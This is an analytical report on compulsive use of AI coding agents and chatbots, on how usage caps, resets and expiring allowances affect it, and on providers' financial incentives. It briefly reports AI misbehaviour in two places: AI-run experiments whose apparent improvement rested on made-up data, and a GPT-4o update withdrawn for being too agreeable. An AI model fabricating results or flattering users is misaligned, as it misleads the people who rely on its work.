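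More commits in the evening do not necessarily mean that developers worked longer in the evening. If AI lets a developer make six changes an hour instead of five, the number rises by 20% with no extra work time. If all commits had increased as much as the merged packages did, the share made outside working hours would have fallen by about 6%. The report does not prove that AI caused the increase, though interviews led the company's chief executive, Lauren Peate, to think that developers were working more because of pressure to produce more.

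LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) cites a study by the workplace-monitoring company ActivTrak that measured time directly. The study covered 163,638 employees in all kinds of jobs from 2023 to 2025 and attributed increases in productive hours of 46% on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays to AI. The added time could be small, since a 46% increase on ten minutes of Saturday work is less than five minutes. LeadDev cautions that it is unclear how much of the change comes from AI and how much from changes in business.

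Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, observed employees at one American technology company. After adopting AI, the employees took on more tasks and worked faster and longer, although the company did not require anyone to use it. Some sent prompts during lunch, or just before leaving their desks so that agents could work while they were away. This is useful evidence of how work spreads into breaks, but other companies may differ.

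*The AI Coding Addiction Report* (Spektor, 2026) surveyed 305 developers who used AI coding tools at least weekly. It comes from Coddy, a company that offers online coding lessons, and is the only survey here that asked developers directly about trouble stopping. Of those surveyed, 43% had continued after hours when they meant to stop, 32% had put off or skipped sleep, and 16% said the strain had affected a friendship or relationship.

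Spektor classed 41% of respondents as "hooked" because they agreed with at least three of four signs, such as losing track of time and telling themselves they would run just one more iteration. People can behave similarly when reading a good novel. Only 25% of all respondents wished they could cut back, so at least 39% of the "hooked" group had no such wish. Some of them may have had a problem anyway, but the label clearly covers more than compulsion. Coddy also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its report ends with an invitation for worried readers to practise coding on its platform.

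The survey compared tools but did not ask about plans or caps. Among Codex users, 62% had kept working after they had planned to stop, compared with 45% for Gemini, 40% for Claude Code and 36% for GitHub Copilot. These figures do not establish whether five-hour windows help people stop. Codex had the highest figure, and OpenAI suspended its five-hour window during the month of the survey, but Copilot had the lowest figure and no such window either. Spektor does not give the number of users of each tool, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

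### Exhaustion and personal accounts

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, use the term "brain fry" for mental fatigue caused by using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. According to Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains*, they link this strain to more errors, decision fatigue and a greater intention to quit one's job. People can be exhausted by AI without using it compulsively, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, an employee who has to check the work of six agents all day can be exhausted and glad to stop when the workday ends.

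The personal accounts come closer to compulsion. In January 2026 Armin Ronacher, the developer with the unused tools, wrote that many programmers had been hit by an "agent coding addiction". He described it this way: "It feels good, we barely sleep, we build amazing things." Eren Celebi, an engineer at the advertising firm WPP, told LeadDev that he worked late because "I can't get myself to get up from the computer", not because anyone told him to.

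Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, told Axios that he could not sleep for months after switching to coding agents and eventually needed prescription medication. This is the most serious harm in any of the developers' accounts. It is unclear whether he could not stop working or could not stop thinking about work after he had stopped.

People may also fail to notice some of the harm. *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)* (Jiralerspong, 2026) describes a researcher who goes from one AI-run experiment a day to ten and feels increasingly productive. An apparent improvement of 15% then turns out to be based on made-up data, with only five distinct examples among 1,000. Jiralerspong, who uses AI for AI research, says that something very similar happened in real life. If this is common, developers may underestimate the harm when they answer surveys such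 as Spektor's, in which 61% said that the rewards outweighed the toll.

### Pressure, novelty and enjoyment

A developer might still be working at two in the morning because of a deadline, a demanding employer, an exciting new tool or compulsion. Researchers can't tell which from a record of hours.

There is good evidence of pressure from employers. Half of the developers in Spektor's survey said their employer now expected more output because of AI. Among senior developers, who were also the most likely to have put off sleep, 62% said so. Scientific American reports that employers often introduce AI after layoffs and expect the remaining staff to do more.

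Axios reports that some companies also treat employees' token use as a sign of productivity. If a company ranks its staff on a leaderboard of token use, employees have a reason to keep agents running overnight whether or not the work is useful. Taking down the leaderboard could end that behaviour, but it would do little for someone with a compulsion.

Celebi and the employees at the company the Berkeley team studied took on longer hours without being told to, so pressure does not explain everything, though people can feel pressure without an order. Doug Sims, a senior engineer at Paramount, told LeadDev that he had a normal social life until some time in 2025, and that his weekends now "just disappear" into side projects. He said he felt like a child in a sweet shop, but was also stressed because he felt he needed to move faster.

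Sims expects the ill effects to ease as the excitement fades. If novelty is the main cause, the same developers should be working fewer late nights after a year or so with the same tools. Researchers could test this by following the developers over time, but not with a single survey.

Some people may enjoy the late nights. Alon Sabi, another developer LeadDev interviewed, also goes to bed later because of coding projects, and once made a game for his family to play together. Because an agent does the typing, he also goes for walks during the working day while he thinks about what to build. He may be happy to lose an hour's sleep for an enjoyable evening.

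The closest figure for compulsive use among developers comes from Spektor's survey, in which 43% said they had kept working when they meant to stop, but that includes people who did so only once. The share who did it often, regretted it and suffered for it would be a much better estimate, but the survey does not report it.

### What each source can show

None of these sources compares people by the size of their usage cap. The table includes what each source recorded about users' plans or limits.

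| Source | Can show | Cannot show | Plan or cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues: 334 Reddit entries | That some users lose control, and how they describe it | How common this is | Not recorded |
| Isbulan and colleagues: 803 Turkish students | That frequent users score higher | At what score a problem begins | Free or paid use, but no caps |
| Suh and colleagues: 114 American adults | That reasons for using AI predict later scores | A reliable rate for all adults | Paid plans for some in the 2024 experiment; none recorded at follow-up |
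| Fang and colleagues: trial with 981 people | Small differences between voice and text | Whether longer use causes dependence | Same high limits for everyone |
| Phang and colleagues: over 3 million conversations | That emotional use is concentrated in a small group | Harm to users' sleep or work | Not compared |
| Multitudes, in Scientific American: over 500 developers | More code submitted outside usual hours | Longer hours, or their cause | None reported |
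| ActivTrak, in LeadDev: 163,638 employees | More working time at weekends | Whether AI or compulsion caused it | None reported |
| Berkeley team, in LeadDev: one company | How AI work spreads into breaks | Whether other companies are similar | None reported |
| "Brain fry" study, in Axios | A link between mental strain and errors | Trouble stopping | None reported |
| Spektor: 305 developers | How many say they have worked on or put off sleep | How many use AI compulsively | Not recorded |
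| Developers' accounts, in LeadDev and Axios | What losing sleep to coding agents is like | How typical it is | No comparison of plans |

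## Do usage limits make compulsive use worse or hold it back?

No published study appears to have compared compulsive use among people with and without usage caps on an AI assistant. The available evidence suggests that a cap can either curb compulsive use or make it worse. People who run out of allowance often stop, at least for a while, but those whose unused allowance is about to expire may stay up to use it.

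### The closest studies

The closest thing to a comparison comes from Midjourney, an image generator that stopped offering free trials. *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (Wang and Lee, 2026) uses more than 1.8 million prompts to compare how behaviour changed on Midjourney and on another platform, BlueWillow. People can improve a picture by rewriting the prompt, or by generating random variations and hoping for a better one. According to a newsletter summary, Science Says' *Show the cost of each AI prompt*, Midjourney users spent 5% more time writing prompts and 8% less generating variations once use had a cost.

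Asking for another random variation is the part of image generation most like pulling a slot machine's lever, so the cost seems to have made prompting slightly less like gambling. The effect was stronger among heavy users. But Wang and Lee measured how people prompted, not whether they had trouble stopping. Science Says recommends showing people how much of their limit they have used. That goes beyond the evidence, because the study can't separate the effect of seeing a meter from the effect of having to pay.

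Even a small obstacle can reduce use. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), 100 Americans answered questions and could click to see an AI's prediction. When the researchers added an extra step on topics where the person did better than the AI, people clicked less often, with no significant change in their accuracy. However, the experiment didn't test usage caps or compulsive use.

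Usage caps affect developers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and only 9% said that cost and usage limits did not affect their use. But the survey was mainly about how developers supervise agents, and the evidence so far on whether limits give people more or fewer free evenings comes mostly from individual users.

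### Unused allowance as a reason to carry on

When Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, appeared on a podcast in March 2026, he had barely typed a line of code since December (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). "I feel nervous when I have subscription left over," he said, according to a transcript, *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*. He compared this to feeling nervous as a doctoral student when his graphics processors were not running.

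Besides worrying about his allowance, he said he felt extremely nervous about not being at the forefront of the field. A cap might not have stopped him, since he advises anyone who runs out of tokens on one service to switch to another.

Naz Avo, who founded a company that makes employee-engagement software, gives a clearer example of harm. He told LeadDev that he would skip sleep, "telling myself I hadn't used up my full daily limits" (*The “just one more prompt” era is here*, 2026). Another developer, whose credits reset every 24 hours, described opening new sessions at the end of the day with nothing urgent to do, because credits were still available. The developer thought about prompts over dinner and had trouble being present with their wife.

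*The Four-Hour Session Treadmill* (2026), a short newsletter post by someone at the University of Virginia, describes evenings spent trying to get everything possible out of a Claude session window. A prompt takes 30 seconds to write and the response might take 30 minutes, so it doesn't feel like work, but the laptop stays open all evening. The writer found that Anthropic's off-peak promotion made this worse, because it doubled the session allowance during the non-working hours they had been trying to keep free. However, the post's main explanation is that Claude Code is so easy to use, which would also be true without a cap.

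Some people have changed when they sleep to fit the limits. ITC.ua's *The developer adapted his sleep to Claude's limits* describes a developer who worked for up to three hours until he hit the limit, slept until it reset, and started again. He had done this for four weeks, taking the idea from lone sailors who sleep in short intervals. He said he was ten times as productive but did not recommend it to others. *Adjusting Sleep to Maximize Claude Pro Subscription Usage*, by mattwiese, describes a similar experiment. Both accounts have a joking tone, so they may be exaggerated.

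Avo stayed up because he had allowance left, while the people who slept around the resets had run out and wanted more. Without a cap, the developer with the sailor's schedule might have slept normally or worked through the night. As one commenter pointed out, a normal night's sleep is surely worth the extra $180 a month for the largest plan.

### A reset that felt like a loss

One developer on the $100 Codex plan set phone reminders for the exact times allowances would refill and kept a browser window open to watch the meter. In July 2026, OpenAI reset everyone's weekly allowance six times in nine days. Most of these resets came when the developer had at least half the allowance left, and each time the developer felt they had "wasted" about $12, half the plan's weekly cost.

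This developer had probably lost nothing, because a reset also starts a new week. The table shows how much someone with half the allowance left could use per day until the next scheduled refill, with and without a reset.

| Allowance left | Days to the scheduled refill | Daily allowance without the reset | After the reset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10% | 14.3% | Gain |
| 50% | 3.5 | 14.3% | 14.3% | No change |
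| 50% | 2 | 25% | 14.3% | Loss |

The developer had been using the whole allowance over a full week, so having half left normally meant about half the week remained. The developer loses nothing from a reset at that point. Most of the July resets came within two days of the previous one, when the next scheduled refill was at least five days away, and anyone with half left then gained from the reset.

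It probably felt like a loss anyway because the meter shows the unused half disappearing, but doesn't show that all the later refills will come sooner. The $12 is also a poor measure of what the allowance was worth to this person, because they were inventing new projects to use it up, and the last prompts of the week were presumably the least useful. After two weeks of resets, they felt annoyed at having to think of more ideas before the next one, and wondered if they were burnt out and needed a break.

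### Running out as a reason to stop

Other users are glad to reach their limit. One programmer in an online discussion deliberately sticks to basic subscriptions. Whenever their enthusiasm for AI gets out of hand, the limit forces them to read a book, go to the gym or talk to people. They sometimes buy extra credits in an emergency, but say the small plan restrains their use.

The person who started the thread *I'm the only one happy with the limits?* on Google's developer forum once had to wait an hour for a reset and spent half of it doing things they enjoyed. They treat running out as a sign that they are doing something wrong or should step back and review their work. Some people who replied agree. One user, who gets only 90 to 120 minutes of work done before hitting the limit and can't afford a bigger plan, also does something else for a few hours but is less happy about it. Another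 had upgraded to Google's most expensive tier and was "struggling to saturate" a five-hour window, even with six projects running at once on three systems.

A cap can also help people plan. According to Digital Today, Ani Potts, a mathematics student at New York University, schedules research and coding for when she has plenty of allowance, and stops or switches to easier tasks when it runs low. Others told the outlet that time away from AI helps them organise their thoughts, though one Canadian developer often has to put a project aside after running out.

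Johanna Larsson's satirical post *How to hit your Claude weekly limit so you can go outside* recommends using up the weekly allowance as fast as possible so that Claude is "not waiting for you anymore". The joke is about people who feel free to stop only when their allowance runs out. A smaller allowance would be a relief to them, and they would go straight back to work after a surprise reset.

These accounts are compatible. The same person could stay up late on Tuesday to use up a session window, then reach the weekly cap on Thursday and have a free weekend. A cap stops people only when they reach it, and Avo's daily limits were too high for him to reach before bedtime. His own rule of closing the laptop by 6 p.m. helped him, and he found that his work improved. We can't tell from these accounts how common either reaction is, because people who feel nothing in particular about their allowance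 rarely write about it.

### Getting one's money's worth

Avo's experience fits the programmer Kenneth Reitz's observation in *Flow State, Metered* that a subscription "quietly turns a ceiling into a target". Unused capacity feels like wasted money, so people look for ways to use it. *Maximize your AI quota* argues that a Claude subscription costs the same for one question a day as for a hundred, and encourages readers to use AI in every part of their day.

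This reasoning often involves the sunk cost fallacy, since staying up late doesn't get the fee back. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested the effect in 1985 on 60 people who came to buy season tickets at a university theatre. They gave some buyers, chosen at random, a discount. Those who paid full price went to an average of 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with 3.3 for those with a discount. In the second half of the season, the difference was no longer significant.

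Other researchers found a similar pattern at a health club whose members paid twice a year. Attendance was highest just after each payment and then fell. If AI subscriptions work the same way, monthly payments could renew the pressure to use the subscription before it fades.

But the effect does not appear everywhere. In a 2010 study of about 1,000 households in Zambia, Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold a water disinfectant at randomly chosen prices. They found no evidence that paying more made people use more of it.

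Many people are happy to pay for things they don't use. One version of this is what economists call flat-rate bias, choosing a fixed fee when paying per use would cost less. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Those who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went only 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. This suggests that unused capacity doesn't strongly motivate most people to use more of what they've paid for.

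Most AI subscribers seem to resemble the gym members. Anthropic expected its weekly caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, so the great majority presumably left some of their allowance unused every week. Unlike a gym membership, an AI plan has a meter that shows exactly what percentage is left. This plausibly makes the waste harder to ignore, but none of these experiments tested that.

The pressure also depends on having a fixed allowance to finish. People with unlimited plans may want their money's worth too, but they have no remaining 20% to use up, so they have less reason to stay up late.

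### Scarcity and attention

A small allowance might also make people think about AI more. In a 2012 paper in the journal *Science*, Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir argued that having too little of something captures attention. They had people play games with either a large or small budget of guesses, shots or seconds. Players with few shots in a game similar to Angry Birds took longer to aim. When they could borrow shots from later rounds with interest, they borrowed too much and did worse than when they could not borrow.

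In their first experiment, with about 60 people, players with few guesses did worse on an attention test afterwards, as if scarcity had tired them out. In 2018, a project that repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* failed to replicate this result in a much larger sample. The original team then repeated all their own experiments with bigger samples. They again found no sign of the tiredness, but the closer focus and the borrowing largely replicated. Another group repeated 20 later studies on scarcity, of which some clearly replicated and some clearly failed.

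The part that held up fits the AI users fairly well. People on a tight allowance plan their prompts and check how much they have left, and concentrating on a few good prompts seems better than sending many careless ones. But the experiments lasted only minutes, involved players who were trying to win a game, and don't show that anyone kept thinking about the game afterward.

The borrowing result is a reason to be wary of the option to buy more usage. A subscriber who has just run out is very focused on the current task, so this may be a bad time to decide whether to pay for another few hours. The comparison is loose because, unlike borrowing, buying credits costs money and does not reduce later allowances.

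### Stopping in the middle of a task

A session limit can stop someone just before their program works. They may then remember the unfinished task better than finished ones (the Zeigarnik effect) or tend to go back to it (the Ovsiankina effect). In *Interruption, recall and resumption*, Ghibellini and Meier (2025) combined the results of earlier experiments and found no memory advantage for unfinished tasks, but a general tendency to resume them.

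The popular idea that unfinished tasks stay on people's minds has weaker support than the simpler idea that people resume them when they can. The time at which an AI subscriber's allowance refills therefore matters. Going back to a task is harmless at two in the afternoon, but if the allowance returns at one in the morning, the same tendency could make someone lose a night's sleep.

Wanting to finish a task also differs from compulsion, because the desire ends when the task does, so it should cause trouble mainly for people who always have another task under way. In Reitz's experience, coding agents make that likely, because waiting for one agent is dull and he opens others to stay absorbed. A limit may then interrupt five tasks instead of one.

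### Forced breaks in gambling

Some gambling operators make players take breaks to help them notice how long they have been playing and how much they have lost. However, *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a theory by the psychiatrist Nathaniel McConaghy that starting a habitual behaviour creates a drive to complete it. If so, a forced break could leave players tense and keener to go on.

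In 2016, Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues tested how breaks affect cravings to gamble. They had 141 university students play simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Students reported stronger cravings to continue after a break, especially the longer one. This is the best experimental support for the view that locking people out of a product makes them want it more.

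The support from this experiment is still modest. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, a Norwegian study, reports criticism that the students in it were not gamblers, had no real money at stake and had played too briefly to become deeply absorbed. The experiment also measured what the students wanted, not what they did afterwards.

Studies of real gamblers have produced mixed results:

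| Study | Break | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7,190 players of Norwegian gambling terminals | 90 seconds after an hour of play | No significant change in the next session; more spending over the next 24 hours |
| 74 regular gamblers in a laboratory | Three minutes | Slower betting during long losing runs |
| 2,021 British online gamblers | 60 minutes after ten deposits within 24 hours | Far more people stopped for the day |

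The Norwegian increase in spending is less worrying than it looks. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* explains that the study compared people who had to stop after an hour with people who had played for slightly less than an hour. Someone who chooses to stop after 58 minutes may be less keen than someone still playing at 60, and if so would probably spend less the next day too.

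The British result is the largest. According to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, the share of people who stopped depositing money rose from 27% to 68% on the day of a break, and the share who stopped gambling rose from 0.1% to 45%. People can easily sit through a 90-second countdown, but an hour is long enough to start doing something else. The length of the break may not fully explain the difference, because the studies also varied in the type of gambling and who had to take a break, among other things.

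A subscriber who uses up a five-hour window in two hours has to wait three hours, and someone who reaches the weekly cap may wait for days. These waits make AI limits more like the British break than the Norwegian one. By analogy, many people who hit a limit in the evening are likely to stop for the night, even if some feel a stronger urge to go on. But a subscriber who runs out ten minutes before a reset will probably just wait.

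### Broadband customers and the price of a prompt

Aviv Nevo, John Turner and Jonathan Williams (2016) studied about 55,000 broadband subscribers in North America, many of whom had a monthly data allowance and paid extra for anything above it. These subscribers cut back when they were likely to exceed the allowance before the month ended, and used more again once a new month began. Nevo and his colleagues estimated that charging for use mainly eliminates traffic that customers don't value much.

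The model behind this is useful for AI as well. A prompt within the allowance has no price, but it may leave too little for a more important job later in the week. Its hidden cost is roughly:

hidden cost = chance of running out before the reset × value of the work it displaces

Suppose a subscriber has a 60% chance of running out before Friday, and if they do, a prompt sent today will have displaced work worth $10. The prompt then has a hidden cost of $6 (60% of $10), so they shouldn't use it on an idle experiment worth $2. If they have no chance of running out, the hidden cost is zero and they may as well try the experiment.

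But on an unlimited plan, too, using a prompt now doesn't leave fewer for later. For someone who weighs tradeoffs this way, a cap can reduce use or move it to another time, but it can't raise total use above what it would be without a cap. When Avo skipped sleep because of his unused limits, something else must have motivated him, such as the feeling of waste or the wish to reach a target. Any claim that caps increase total use therefore depends on psychological effects like these, for which the evidence is mixed. Caps can move use to worse hours even without such effects, because someone who has run out can start again when the limit refills at one in the morning.

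Broadband data are the best real-world evidence here of how people behave under a cap, but they cover monthly billing periods. With a five-hour window, people may face the same decisions about usage several times a day. A household that runs low on data also has little reason to set an alarm for the next refill.

### Which features push which way?

Several features are called "caps", and they could have opposite effects. The table shows whether each is likely to make compulsive use worse or hold it back in someone who already has trouble stopping.

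| Feature | Likely effect | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| A cap low enough to reach before bedtime | Restrains use | Broadband customers; users of small plans |
| A cap that the person seldom reaches | Little restraint, and it may become a target | Avo and Karpathy |
| Unused allowance that expires | Encourages unnecessary use | Users' accounts; season tickets, at first |
| A refill late at night | Moves use into sleeping hours | Developers who slept between windows |
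| A stop in the middle of a task | Brings the person back after the refill | Ghibellini and Meier |
| A wait of an hour or more | Often ends the session for the day | British gamblers |
| Credits and paid resets | Remove the restraint for anyone willing to pay | How the plans work |
| Surprise resets | Undo the restraint and reward fast use | The developer on the $100 plan |

The evidence that usage caps restrain compulsive use is stronger than the evidence that they make it worse. The evidence for restraint includes the behaviour of thousands of customers and gamblers, while the evidence for harm consists of individual accounts, a short experiment with students and a sunk cost effect that fades or fails to appear. A weekly cap with no way to pay for more would probably reduce total use by the people who use AI most, but selling those people extra credits would remove much of this benefit.

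The five-hour window is harder to judge. It gives people regular reasons to stop, but also regular times to come back, and any unused allowance expires when each window ends. It also does little for someone with a late-night attachment to a chatbot, since they may never reach a limit.

### An experiment that would settle it

OpenAI may already have the data for a partial answer, because in August 2026 it restored the five-hour window for Plus but not for Pro. The company could compare how late-night use changed on the two plans:

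effect of the window = change on Plus − change on Pro

If the share of prompts sent between midnight and 5 a.m. fell from 12% to 10% on Plus and from 12% to 11% on Pro, the window would account for one percentage point of the fall on Plus. OpenAI would have to count messages that people typed, not tokens, because an agent can run all night while its owner sleeps. Plus and Pro subscribers may also respond differently to events such as a new model, and OpenAI couldn't tell from a log of prompts whether anyone regretted staying up.

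A randomised trial would be more convincing. A provider could recruit volunteers who often keep working after they mean to stop, and assign them at random to one of three versions of the same plan:

1. No cap.
2. A weekly cap and five-hour windows, with unused allowance expiring as it does now.
3. An allowance that builds up at the same rate as in the second version but never expires.

Participants would not be able to buy more usage, since that would blur the difference between the groups. They would also report their use of other AI services, because otherwise someone who followed Karpathy's advice and switched would appear to have stopped.

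Each morning, participants would say when they planned to finish that day, and the researchers would compare this with when they actually finished. Participants would also wear a wristband to measure their sleep. Fang and colleagues did not record what time of day people used ChatGPT in their four-week trial, so they could not tell whether heavier use cut into the night. The researchers would also ask about failed attempts to cut down and check how much useful work people completed. The new trial should last at least three months, so that any early excitement has time to fade.

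The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, a common approximation is:

people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average share of people with the problem across two groups, and d is the difference between the groups' shares. If 20% of people in one group and 15% in another regularly lose sleep to AI, then p is 0.175, d is 0.05, and each group needs about 920 people. That is roughly 2,800 people in all, or about 0.03% of the 9 million who were using Codex and ChatGPT Work in July.

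Gambling companies have already run trials like this. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* describes one that ran for about five weeks in spring 2020. Researchers randomly assigned online gamblers who had reached a mandatory break to different kinds of break, and the control group kept the existing 90-second pause. An AI provider could similarly keep its current limits for one group and change only what happens to unused allowance for another.

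If the people with no cap lost the most sleep, caps would be holding compulsive use back. If the people with expiring allowances lost more sleep than those who could save theirs, expiry would be making compulsive use worse. Both could be true, in which case a provider could keep its caps and let subscribers carry over unused allowance.

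## Do AI companies gain when people use their products compulsively?

A provider has more reason to let subscribers carry over unused allowance if it earns nothing extra from people who have trouble stopping. Its earnings from them depend on how it charges. For example, a subscriber might pay a flat $20 a month and use $5 of computing, which leaves the provider $15. If the subscriber then starts running coding agents every evening and weekend and the computing cost rises to $60, the provider loses $40 a month.

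### Who pays for the extra use

With a flat fee and no cap, the provider now loses $40 a month on this person. Real losses may be much larger. Anthropic reported, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that one subscriber on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage", presumably in dollars at the prices developers pay.

A cap limits the loss, and credits can turn it into a profit. Suppose the cap stops this subscriber once their use has cost the company $20, and they buy credits for the other $40 of computing at 50% above cost. They pay $60 for the credits, $20 more than that computing costs the company.

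| What the subscriber does | Pays | Costs the provider | Provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light use on the $20 plan | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| Heavy use with no cap | $20 | $60 | −$40 |
| Heavy use until the cap | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Heavy use with credits | $80 | $60 | $20 |
| Heavy use on a $100 plan | $100 | $60 | $40 |

The cap and the markup are invented, because providers don't publish their costs. But with any markup above 37.5%, a heavy user who buys credits is worth more to the provider than a light user who doesn't.

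An upgrade to a $100 plan brings the provider more revenue, but the plan may also come with five times the allowance. If the subscriber uses all of it, serving them costs $100 and the provider makes no profit. The most profitable customer upgrades for fear of running out and then uses very little, like the gym members who paid $70 a month and seldom went.

Paid resets work in a similar way. In this example, a week's allowance costs the provider about $5. If it sold a reset for $8, it would keep about $3 from a buyer who used the whole reset and the full $8 from one who used none of it. The provider gains when people run out and want to continue badly enough to buy a reset, whether or not they use it.

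Charging by the token also rewards a provider for putting more computing into each job. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, modelled services that bill customers for reasoning they never see, and measured costs on 106 programming tasks. For the three AI systems whose prices they had, the bill always rose faster than the computing cost as the system made more attempts at a task. A fixed price gives the provider no extra revenue for those attempts. They can still be worth paying for. If wrong answers do no harm, the extra attempts are worthwhile when:

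value of a correct answer > extra cost ÷ extra chance of a correct answer

If extra work on a request adds 50 cents in computing and waiting costs and raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, a correct answer has to be worth more than $5 to justify it. The model covers the work done on a single request, not how often someone comes back, so it is better evidence about overspending than about compulsion.

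Compulsive use can also cost the provider little. Someone who talks to a chatbot until four every morning may cost only $5 a month to serve if the model is small. On a $20 subscription, that leaves $15 a month. If the attachment keeps them subscribed for two years instead of six months, the provider gains an extra $270. A flat fee gives providers a reason not to encourage expensive use, but they still gain from keeping a low-cost customer who can't leave.

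### When advertisers pay

In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads on its free plan and its $8 Go plan in the United States (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). Plus and Pro would stay free of ads. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's US ad pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, according to Babu's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026), which also reported that OpenAI had just put David Dugan, a former advertising executive at Meta, in charge of ad sales. By the end of August, annualized ad revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

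That is about 8 cents a month for each of the more than 1 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. The figure must be higher for people who see ads, but it is probably far below the extra $55 a month that the heavy user in the example costs. Advertising therefore gives a provider little reason to encourage long jobs by coding agents. It rewards frequent use that costs little to serve, such as ordinary conversation. Most of the self-described addicts in the Reddit study were having conversations with fictional characters or companions.

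An hour of chat in which the user clicks on nothing may earn very little, because most ad campaigns now charge by the click or aim for an outcome such as a sale. But every conversation is another chance to show an ad, and OpenAI has been adding places for them. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes a format that fills the processing time between prompts. The examples in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) show ads on screen while ChatGPT generates an image. Someone who keeps asking for one more variation could now create a new advertising slot with each request.

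A cap on a free plan saves the provider computing costs, but if the plan carries ads, the cap also limits how many ads the provider can show. OpenAI presented its ads partly as a way to give people "fewer usage limits".

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought this would be harder to keep than the company's promise about personal data.

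Anthropic has ruled out ads in Claude for now, and it used that position as marketing in a Super Bowl commercial that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "clearly dishonest", according to PPC Land. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, but ads would add a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept apart from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people spend and how often they return. Companies that sell subscriptions also gain from return visits, since people tend to cancel what they have stopped using.

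### Resets and rivals

A subscriber who runs out of allowance has time to try another company's product. Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2026), felt that OpenAI's July resets were wasting his allowance. He suspects that OpenAI used them to keep power users from trying rival products, which he calls "the cynical take". The timing fits his suspicion, because rivals released several strong models that month, including Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3.

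The arithmetic also makes this plausible. The heavy user on the $100 plan brings in $40 a month after costs, or $480 a year. A weekly refill on that plan costs at most about $25, so a reset pays for itself if it stops one such subscriber in 19 from leaving for a year. But Woolf points out that if resets keep coming this often, he might as well go back to the $20 plan. He had upgraded partly because he kept hitting the five-hour limit, and subscribers would lose that reason to upgrade if the company removed the limit.

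Anthropic gave subscribers more time with Fable 5 in the same month, apparently in response to competition. Willison (2026) linked the decision to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considered a model of the same class. Anthropic had originally attributed the cutoff to a shortage of computing capacity. When companies compete this way, subscribers get more access and have to stop less often.

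### What the companies say they want

OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention." It said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break.

However, OpenAI also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. That measure does not distinguish a translator who opens ChatGPT every morning for work from someone who returns every day after failing three times to delete it.

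OpenAI's separate rules for model behavior, the *Model Spec* (2025), bar a model from pursuing revenue or trying to sell upgrades for their own sake. In one example, a free user who is short of money wants quick coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and explain that the free one may be enough. An answer that begins "You should definitely upgrade!" breaks the rule.

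OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this section of the Model Spec as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the rules, and explains that the rules cover the model and not the entire product. A model could therefore follow them while the app around it displayed an offer to buy a reset.

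Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), has a more useful test. It says Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because they value the friendship and not out of compulsion.

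The same test would work for usage caps. A subscriber who stays up until 2 a.m. to use up an allowance before it expires may well not endorse that in the morning. But the constitution covers Claude's behavior, and Anthropic decides separately how to sell access to Claude.

### Does practice match?

OpenAI cared about return visits before its August 2025 statement. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times. OpenAI was then preparing an update to its GPT-4o model, but it soon withdrew the update for being too agreeable.

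In October, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to The Decoder's account of the same investigation. OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The target shows that daily use had become a goal in itself, whereas in its August statement OpenAI had described return visits as a sign that the product was useful. It doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to use ChatGPT compulsively, because the company could have met the target by attracting new people.

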